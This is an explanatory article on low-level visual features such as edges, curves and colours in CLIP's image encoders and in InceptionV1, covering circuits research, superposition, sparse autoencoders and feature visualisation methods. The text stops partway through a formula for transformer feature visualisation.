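# Low-level visual features in CLIP and their use in explaining how the model works

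## What is CLIP, and what counts as a low-level feature in it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Many other systems now use the image network, called the image encoder, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes it as arguably the default choice for the visual part of language models that accept images.

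The image encoder starts from pixels, which record only colour and brightness at a point, and produces a vector that can be used to tell one breed of dog from another. One would expect the network to compute simpler properties in between, such as where an edge lies, which way a line runs, and what colour or texture a region has. Researchers call these properties low-level features or visual primitives, and they call a part of the network that responds selectively to one of them a detector.

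### How CLIP learns

Training runs in batches of $N$ images and their $N$ captions; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. The image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector, the text encoder does the same for caption $j$, and a learned linear map brings both to a common length, such as 512 numbers. After rescaling, every vector has length 1. Call them $u_i$ and $v_j$. Their dot product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A full batch gives about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. The loss that training reduces is a symmetric cross-entropy:

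$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which is learned along with the model's weights, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. If the right caption's similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than a wrong caption's, the right caption is about 4 times as probable at $\tau = 0.07$, the value at the start of training. At 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it is about 22,000 times as probable.

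This loss has no term for edges or colours. The CLIP paper reports that both networks were trained from scratch, so *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) is wrong to describe an initial training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Any edge and colour detectors in the image encoder must therefore have emerged because they helped, directly or indirectly, to match pictures with text. Colour detectors may help more directly than edge detectors, since captions often name colours but few describe the orientation of an edge.

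To classify an image, the user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. In effect, the text encoder supplies the weights of a linear classifier whose only input is the image's vector. Fine visual detail can affect that vector. While looking for duplicates in their data, Radford and colleagues noticed that copies of a picture with fur or stripes could have surprisingly low similarity if different algorithms had resized them.

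### The two kinds of image encoder

OpenAI trained five CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder and three with a vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. CLIP uses a modified ResNet, a standard convolutional design. Among other changes, it blurs slightly before reducing resolution, and it replaces the usual final average over all positions with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. The output is then a sum over positions and over parallel components of the pooling layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) uses this sum to work out what single neurons contribute.

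The vision transformer comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, and CLIP follows their design closely. It begins by cutting the image into square patches. In the model ViT-B/16 the image measures 224 by 224 pixels and each patch 16 by 16, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The first layer multiplies these by a learned matrix, and the result is the patch embedding. In ViT-B/16 it also happens to have 768 numbers. Other versions differ:

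| Model | Patches | Numbers per patch | Numbers per token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 3,072 | 768 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 768 | 768 | 12 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 588 | 1,024 | 24 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 576 | 588 | 1,024 | 24 |

The network adds a learned position embedding to each patch embedding, because the later layers would otherwise have no information about where a patch came from. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. For ViT-B/16, this makes 197 tokens in total.

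Each of the 12 layers then does two things. Attention moves information between tokens. Every attention head (ViT-B/16 has 12 per layer) computes three short vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each 64 numbers long. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}}}$$

and the head's result for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which a further matrix maps back to 768 numbers. The second step is a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). It works on each token separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and shrinks the result back to 768.

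Neither step overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was there before:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

These formulas leave out a rescaling step before each operation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that carries information between all layers. The paper studies language models, but the structure is the same here. A direction that an early layer adds to the stream stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model projects the class token's vector to the 512 numbers that it compares with text.

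### What a patch filter does with an edge

Before ViT-B/16 adds the position embedding, each number in a patch embedding is a weighted sum of the patch's 768 pixel values. The model's first layer is therefore a bank of 768 linear filters, each the size of one patch.

A miniature version shows how such a filter responds to an edge. Take grey patches of 4 by 4 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a filter with weight −1 in its two left columns and +1 in its two right columns. On a uniform patch the positive and negative weights cancel and the response is 0. On a patch whose left half is black and right half white, the response is 8. Now put two patches side by side, eight columns in all, and move the edge to the right one pixel at a time:

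| Black columns, from the left | Left patch's response | Right patch's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 |

With four black columns, the edge lies exactly on the border between the patches. It is as sharp as before, but this filter gives 0 in both patches because one is all black and the other all white. The first layer alone cannot detect that edge, though it can still preserve the information needed to do so. A filter with weight +1 everywhere would give 0 on the left and 16 on the right, and an attention head in a later layer could combine information from the two tokens. A convolutional network largely avoids the problem because its filter positions overlap.

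The filter's response is also ambiguous. A response of 4 can come from a full-contrast edge one pixel off centre or from a centred edge with half the contrast, and distinguishing the two requires several filters. Swapping black and white changes a response of 8 to −8. Responding the same way to both versions requires a non-linear step, which the patch embedding lacks. In the real model, each filter also has separate weights for red, green and blue. A filter that weights all three equally measures brightness, while one with opposite weights for red and green responds to a difference in hue.

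*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives evidence that the patch grid matters in practice, though in a vision transformer trained on labelled images rather than in CLIP. The paper reports a first-layer detector for L-shaped corners that responds when the corner lies within one patch but fails when the same corner is split between patches.

### Neurons, features and superposition

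A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, such as one of the 3,072 numbers inside an MLP or one channel of a convolutional layer. A feature is a direction in that output space that represents one property of the input. If the directions are $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and the strengths of the properties are $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the output is approximately $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A feature does not necessarily line up with a single neuron.

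Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why single neurons sometimes correspond to features. When a layer applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, the coordinates become special, and this somewhat encourages features to align with them during training. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating it, and the matrices around it to match, would give the same model, so there is little reason to expect its single coordinates to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in layers that have such a function. They also say that "feature" is hard to define. "A property people can understand" leaves out properties nobody has understood yet, so they lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron", which they concede is slightly circular.

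Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet encoders. They used their own judgement to classify 76% as interpretable and 18% as polysemantic, and could make no sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was so small, the interpretable share of the whole layer could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

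The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions, with red, green and blue pointing 120 degrees apart. The network can read off red by taking the dot product with the red direction. Pure red gives 1, while pure green or blue gives −0.5, which a non-linear function can cut to 0, so a single colour can be read perfectly. Red and green together give 0.5 each, which is weaker but still readable. All three at once cancel to 0. The scheme is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at the same time.

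Elhage and colleagues found this behaviour in small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have far more room for features. It is harder to establish how much of this room real networks use, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy models.

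A researcher who inspects CLIP's neurons one by one may therefore miss an edge or colour feature that is spread over many of them. Much recent work instead uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 49,152 features for CLIP models that represent each token with 768 numbers. The researchers choose the size of the set, so 49,152 is not a count of the features in CLIP.

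### Three meanings of "low-level"

People use "low-level" for a simple property of the stimulus, such as an edge or a colour, that can be defined in terms of pixels without naming an object. They also use it for whatever a network computes in its early layers, and for whatever depends on only a small area of the image. In a convolutional network, features that are low-level in one sense tend to be low-level in the others, because an early filter covers only a few pixels, which can hold only a simple pattern. Arias and colleagues rely on this link when they explain that certain colour neurons appear in CLIP's earlier layers because colour is a low-level property.

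Yet Goh and colleagues found colour neurons in the last convolutional layer. One of them responds to yellow things, and also to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Yellow is as simple a property as one could name, but the neuron sits about as far from the pixels as a convolutional neuron can, and a plain colour filter would not respond to a printed word. The same happens in transformers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, matched the outputs of attention heads with short descriptions. Near the end of a 24-layer model they found one head that they labelled "Colors" and another that they labelled "Textures". (Their models were OpenCLIP versions, open reproductions of CLIP trained on a different collection of captioned images.)

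Features in an early layer can depend on a large area of the image, because every token in a vision transformer can attend to every other token from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance in their own models, which were not CLIP, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches.

A feature in a late layer also need not respond to a large area of the image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features from the last layer of three CLIP transformers. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most, cropped each image twice with a shift of one patch, and compared where the feature was active in the region shared by both crops. If the activity stayed on the same content, they counted the feature as local, and otherwise as global.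 The largest group of features was local. The test measures stability, and area is only inferred from it, but Ro and colleagues are right to warn that a feature labelled "dog" may respond mainly to a patch of fur.

Of the three meanings, the simple property is the most useful for explaining CLIP, because it lets us measure depth and area instead of fixing them by definition.

Simple features matter most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. An experimenter can draw an edge at any angle, width or contrast and plot the response, but can't test every possible image of a dog. The earliest filters act directly on pixels, so researchers can check their weights against their behaviour. Some simple detectors, such as those for curves, also appear in many vision models,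 so work on one model may carry over to others. The larger hope is to trace circuits in which edge detectors feed curve detectors and curve detectors feed object detectors, until researchers can explain a classification or a mistake in terms of parts that people understand. Elhage and colleagues wanted such explanations to diagnose safety problems in AI models and perhaps to anticipate new ones.

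## Why did researchers start with edges and curves?

The plan to trace circuits from edges up to objects is slightly older than CLIP. In March 2020, a team at OpenAI began a series of short articles called "Circuits" in Distill, an online machine learning journal. The team mainly studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet classes. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that the team could hope to look at every one.

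Researchers began with the first five layers because these contain only 1,056 neurons, and a researcher can follow any circuit in them back to the image in a few steps. Curve detectors also made a good test case. Hardly anyone disputed that vision networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces, and curve detectors fall in between.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

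In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with three claims that they called speculative and deliberately stated strongly.

The first claim is that features are the basic units of a neural network, that they correspond to directions in a layer's output, and that people can study and understand them. Olah and colleagues believed this mainly because they had spent thousands of hours looking at neurons and found the typical one understandable. Sceptics had argued that networks rely mostly on texture, or on patterns that people can't perceive, and that apparently meaningful neurons may be misread. Olah and colleagues conceded that the dispute was hard to state, because people lacked clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector whose response happens to correlate with the object.

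The second claim is that the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand. Each InceptionV1 neuron takes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. If we know what two connected neurons respond to, the weight between them should make sense. In one example, a car detector has positive weights for windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In another, separate groups of neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each group inhibits the other, and a later neuron combines them to detect dog heads facing either way.

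The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. Of the three claims, it matters most for CLIP and had the weakest support. The team had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, all convolutional classifiers, and a couple of low-level features in models trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal". They wrote that better evidence would come from finding the same features in many models and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses are not enough, because different features, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector, would also be highly correlated.

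### InceptionV1's first five layers

| Layer | Neurons | Detectors that appear or become prominent |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour contrast, which make up most of the layer |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor filters, more tolerant colour-contrast detectors |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, small circles, triangles, black-and-white detectors, 15 high-low frequency detectors |
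| mixed3b | 480 | 10 curve detectors, object boundaries, parted fur, crude heads |

A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades towards its borders. Its weight at the point $(x, y)$ is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

where $x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ and $y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$. The cosine produces the stripes. Their wavelength is $\lambda$, the angle $\theta$ turns them, and the phase $\varphi$ slides them sideways. The exponential makes them fade, over a distance that $\sigma$ sets, and $\gamma$ controls how elongated the patch is. With $\varphi = 0$ there is a positive stripe in the middle with a negative one on each side, so the filter responds to a bright line. With $\varphi = -90°$ the weights are negative just left of the centre and positive just right of it, much like the filter of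 −1s and +1s in the miniature example of the patch embedding, and the filter responds to an edge.

Adding 180° to the phase reverses the sign of every weight. Gabor filters in InceptionV1 nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, and the second layer uses these pairs. The miniature filter gave 8 for an edge from black to white and −8 for the reverse. After ReLU, these become 8 and 0. The filter's negative gives 0 and 8, so a neuron that adds the two gets 8 for both edges. A complex Gabor filter combines several filters of similar orientation in this way, so it responds to an edge whichever side is darker and tolerates small shifts in position.

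Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other. By mixed3a there are also detectors for the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative connections from colour detectors, so any colour suppresses them.

The third layer combines adjacent Gabor responses to detect lines and tiny curves. In mixed3b, boundary detectors combine edges with changes in colour and texture, and it is debatable whether these features are still "low-level".

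### Testing the curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The team expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence, four about what the neurons respond to and three about the weights.

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. For these neurons it produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the response, so the results are evidence that curves cause these neurons to respond, though they show little about how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs.

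The team collected ImageNet images at every level of activation of neuron 379. Well-formed curves at the right angle produced the strongest responses, and flattened or tilted curves produced weaker ones. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels matched the strong responses well, but strong responses are rare, and many images without an obvious curve activated the neuron weakly. When the team weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, because tracing the response back through the weights often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. This reasoning is partly circular, since the team used the neuron's own inputs to overrule the human label.

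Drawings give researchers more control over angle and curvature. Synthetic curves drove the detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to ImageNet images, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. The drawings also exposed a weakness in the detectors, whose response sometimes moved by several standard deviations after changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see.

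The fourth test used tuning curves, a method from neuroscience. The experimenter takes an image that strongly activates one detector, rotates it in small steps, and records how every detector in the family responds at each step. Each detector's response, plotted against angle, peaks around one orientation. As one detector stops responding, the next begins, which is good evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. But when the team plotted the responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom.

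A tuning curve can only reveal a property the experimenter thought to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) tries to overcome this limit by applying dimensionality reduction to the activations and then visualising points along each resulting axis. The method recovered the known dimensions of an artificial set of Gabor filters and those the paper had hypothesised for InceptionV1's first two layers.

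### How lines become a curve

The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. Write $a_k(p)$ for the response of an earlier detector $k$ at position $p$. The response of a curve detector with orientation $\theta$ is then approximately

$$a_\theta(p)=\max\left(0,\; b+\sum_k\sum_d W_{\theta k}(d)\,a_k(p+d)\right)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $d$ runs over a 5 by 5 grid of neighbouring positions. (The formula ignores one ReLU inside the layer, as the team did when they displayed the weights.) For each earlier detector there is thus a small map of 25 weights that shows where its response helps and where it hurts.

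An arch detector, for example, has positive weights for line detectors wherever a line would be tangent to the arch, with rising lines on the left, level lines at the top, and falling lines on the right. It also receives input from the smaller early curve detectors. Those with the same orientation have positive weights all along the arch and weights near zero or slightly negative around it. Those with the opposite orientation, which respond to a cup shape, have negative weights along the arch, so a cup-shaped curve there lowers the response.

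Line detectors have their own circuit. A detector for horizontal lines has positive weights for colour changes across the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights for colour changes along it. This helps explain how a line or curve detector can respond to a boundary between colours without being tied to a particular pair.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the weights rotate along with the features. If $T$ turns both the earlier detector $a$ and the later detector $b$ by the same angle, then approximately

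$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

once the weight map itself has been turned as well. Anyone who has worked out the arch has therefore mostly worked out the other nine detectors. Similar symmetries hold for hue and, between layers, for size. They are only approximate, and a single detector may have a connection that its siblings lack.

The best evidence that the team understood the curve circuit is that they rebuilt it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial network without training it, using a small program based on their account of the algorithm to set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial detectors behaved much like the natural ones. They worked less well with varied colours and textures, so the account explains the geometry better than it explains what makes the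 natural detectors robust.

### A feature nobody had predicted

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, about 6% of that layer, offer a reply to the objection that people find edges and curves in a network because they expect to. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these neurons, which the team discovered while working through the layer systematically. Each responds to fine detail, or high spatial frequency, on one side of its field and a smooth or blurry area on the other. This pattern typically occurs where a sharp object, such as the mesh of a microphone, is in front of an out-of-focus background. The neurons also respond where only the texture changes, as between the brushed metal and shiny screen of an MP3 player, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

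The team drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

The weights explain how. For all fifteen neurons, most of the strong inputs from the previous layer fall into the same two groups, one responding to fine textures and one to coarse textures. A matrix factorisation makes this precise:

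$$W_i(c,d)\approx H_c\,S_i(d)+L_c\,R_i(d)$$

Here $W_i(c,d)$ is the weight from input neuron $c$ at position $d$ to detector $i$. The nonnegative numbers $H_c$ and $L_c$ give each input neuron's share in the fine and coarse groups, which are the same for all the detectors. The detectors differ only in their spatial maps $S_i$ and $R_i$, which have opposite signs. Rotating both maps gives the next detector in the family. When the team showed the network patterns of a single frequency, the fine group responded to fine patterns and the coarse group to coarse ones, as expected, and the responses depended little on orientation.

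In the next layer, mixed3b, the high-low detectors mainly help find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind, and many of these respond the same way whichever side is blurry. The article also reports similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

*Zoom In* had mentioned that some neuroscientists suggested such detectors might exist in animals. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice, trained a network to predict the responses, and used it to generate 20 very different images that should all activate a given neuron. When the same mice were shown these images, their neurons responded about 75% as strongly as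 they did to the single best image. For many neurons, one part of the receptive field responded to any crop of a texture, usually a fine one, while the other part needed a fixed, coarser pattern. The resemblance is striking but inexact, because the coarse group in InceptionV1 does not depend on one fixed pattern.

### Objections and replies

Much of this work relies on people looking at pictures and naming what they see. The team admitted that its neuron families were ad hoc, that some were grouped for convenience, and that it had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. *Zoom In* defended the qualitative approach by noting that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and argued that a claim about a circuit can be proved wrong because it predicts what will happen when someone edits the weights. Olah gave an example in his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. After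 the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

A second check was to predict the features of a new network. Olah and colleagues trained a model in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies, and found that it learned curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. This is some evidence, although the same people judged the similarity, again by eye, and the model classified images very badly.

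The charge of cherry-picking is harder to answer. The team acknowledged choosing examples for clarity. The four curve detectors in one diagram, for instance, had unusually clean weights and even spacing. To let readers check, they published each early neuron with its 50 strongest connections in either direction. Olah said in his talk that they understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If the 80% figure applies to the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, they understood about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000, or roughly a quarter. An account that works for edges and curves may therefore be a poor guide to how much of the whole network people can understand.

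The Gabor filters and colour contrasts in the first layer of InceptionV1 are also messier than the textbook versions. The researchers guessed that the training signal had reached this layer only weakly, because the model predates some training methods that are now standard. A version trained with one of these methods, batch normalisation, has cleaner filters, which fits the guess but doesn't prove it.

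In 2020 the team had no good way to deal with polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The network also sometimes mixes features it had already separated. It has a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next, many of which mainly detect dogs.

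### The missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers return to this problem. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons.

Gorton used the same kind of drawn curves as the Circuits team and found features that closely matched the known curve neurons. Other features responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons, so the detectors that had seemed to be missing were present as combinations of neurons. One known neuron responds to curves at two very different angles, and the SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each angle and one that still responded to both. To check whether the third was an error of the method, Gorton trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features. The feature for both angles became weaker and the two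 single-angle features became stronger, as expected if the neuron holds two curve features in superposition.

The gains extended beyond curves. A second-layer neuron that the Circuits team could not categorise was separated into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters.

Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples without a systematic count. It measures what the new features respond to but leaves open whether later layers use them. This matters for the gaps between curve neurons, because a suitable sum of two neighbouring ones would respond to the angles between them even if the network never used that sum as a unit. For the last two layers, she trained the SAEs on only one of the parallel branches that InceptionV1 divides its filters into. In a later run on all the branches of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had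 only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed this up and also reports examples of superposition across layers.

### Why the results might not carry over to CLIP

Convolution made InceptionV1 unusually easy to study. The same filter slides over the whole image, so the network needs one neuron per feature, while an animal's brain needs tens of thousands of copies. Olah and colleagues call this one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists. A vision transformer also reuses its weights, but only in steps of a whole patch, so the miniature filter's response changed as the edge moved. Larger shapes also cross the borders between patches. For example, a quarter circle with a 60-pixel radius spans nearly four 16-pixel patches in each direction, so no single patch contains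 the curve.

The transformer has to use attention to join the pieces, which makes it harder to read circuits from the weights. In InceptionV1, a line detector two steps to the left always has the same effect on a given curve detector. In a transformer, the effect of one token on another depends on the attention weight $A_{ij}$, which the model recomputes for every image and which can link any two patches, so there is no fixed 5 by 5 map to inspect. Each layer also takes its input from the residual stream, not from a list of neurons that researchers have already named.

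The training task may matter just as much. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, which probably explains why InceptionV1 has neurons that detect parted fur, and training on captions rewards other distinctions. In his talk, Olah mentions models trained to play Atari games that seem to have learned few meaningful features. Three years later, in the informal note *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) still held that many features appear in a wide range of vision models, but he presented no new comparison. The networks in which the Circuits team found curve and high-low frequency detectors were all convolutional, and none was trained on captions. CLIP's vision transformers differ from them in both respects, while its ResNet encoders differ mainly in the training task. A feature present in the ResNets but absent from the transformers would therefore suggest that the architecture caused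 the difference.

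## How are low-level features found and displayed?

To compare CLIP's encoders with InceptionV1, researchers first have to find out what CLIP's units (neurons or features) respond to. Tuning curves help only once researchers have a guess to test, and ViT-B/16 has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, so they need quick ways to form a first guess. They collect images that activate a unit, generate one that does, or use a program to assign the unit a word. Because many neurons are polysemantic, researchers also apply these methods to sparse autoencoder features.

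### Top-activating images and patches

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the encoder and look at the ones a unit responds to most strongly. OpenAI used this method, together with feature visualisation, to study RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. It published the top images and visualisations for every neuron in an online catalogue called Microscope.

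In a vision transformer, a unit has a separate activation for every token, so the researcher must reduce 196 patch activations to one number before ranking whole images. Averaging them hides small features. Suppose a line detector has an activation of 10 in one patch and 0 elsewhere. Its average is about 0.05, so an image with an activation of 0.1 in every patch would rank higher. Taking the maximum avoids this, but the viewer still sees the whole image, and the relevant patch is about 0.5% of it. The top images for a horizontal line detector might show a shelf, a ship and a flag, and nobody would guess from those that the unit detects horizontal lines.

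*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that sparse-autoencoder features from early layers often respond in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the researchers learned little about them from whole images. When they put the most strongly activating patches side by side, the early features were consistently interpretable. They also displayed the classes of the images, which helps more with late features.

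*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets the user start from a picture instead. The user marks some patches, and the program adds up each feature's activations over them, picks the features with the highest totals, and retrieves other images that activate those features. A user who marks a striped patch can see whether the autoencoder has a feature for stripes or only one for shirts.

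A cropped patch can also mislead, because after a few layers of attention a token holds information from other parts of the image. A plain blue patch, for example, may activate a feature because of the boat next to it. Position features respond at a fixed place whatever the image shows there, so their top patches have nothing visible in common. The residual replacement paper finds them by measuring how much a feature's activity depends on the patch's location, and displays them as a map of average activation over the patch grid.

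The images at the top of the list are also only a small sample of what a unit responds to. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) looked further down the list for neurons in two convolutional classifiers. Their descriptions of the neurons usually fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only loosely related. Descriptions of colours still fitted better than descriptions of objects, partly because any large image set contains many red things but few examples of any one object.

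Even so, the list is a useful check on a researcher's own choice of pictures. Stevens and colleagues searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. They found one that responded to their Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet were of lamps.

### Feature visualisation

Photographs come with things that merely accompany the cause of a response. If a neuron's top images are all zebras, it may detect stripes, hooves or dry grass. Feature visualisation, which the Circuits team used on curve detectors, tries to remove the accompaniments by generating an image from noise. At each step, the program updates the image $x$ by the rule

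$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The derivative gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the activation. A stripe detector should end up with stripes and no zebra.

In practice, this plain version doesn't work. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article that studied InceptionV1 (which it calls GoogLeNet), reports that it produces mostly noise, meaning fine patterns that strongly excite the network but don't occur in photographs. Part of the cause seems to be layers that skip positions as they reduce resolution, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

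A common remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image at each step. Both also discourage real edges. A row of eight pixels with one edge in it has a single jump in brightness, while a row that alternates between black and white has seven, so the penalty is largest for the pattern that a detector for fine stripes would need. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step suppresses noise without penalising edges directly. A second model, trained on photographs, can also be used to keep the image realistic. This produces the best-looking pictures, but viewers can't tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

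In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues reported difficulty getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remained unclear, and concentrated on RN50x4 instead. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports a similar problem with large classifiers, including a vision transformer, on which methods without a learned image model still failed. It proposes a replacement that constrains the strength of each spatial frequency in the image. The *VITAL* method (2025) aims to make the pictures easier to understand. Its tests cover three convolutional networks and two large vision transformers, but not CLIP.

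Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, worked out how to apply the method to transformers. Write $A_{p,i}(x)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ at patch $p$ in the chosen layer. They look for the image

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\sum_k\left(\sum_p A_{p,i}(r_k(x))-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(r_k(x))\right)$$

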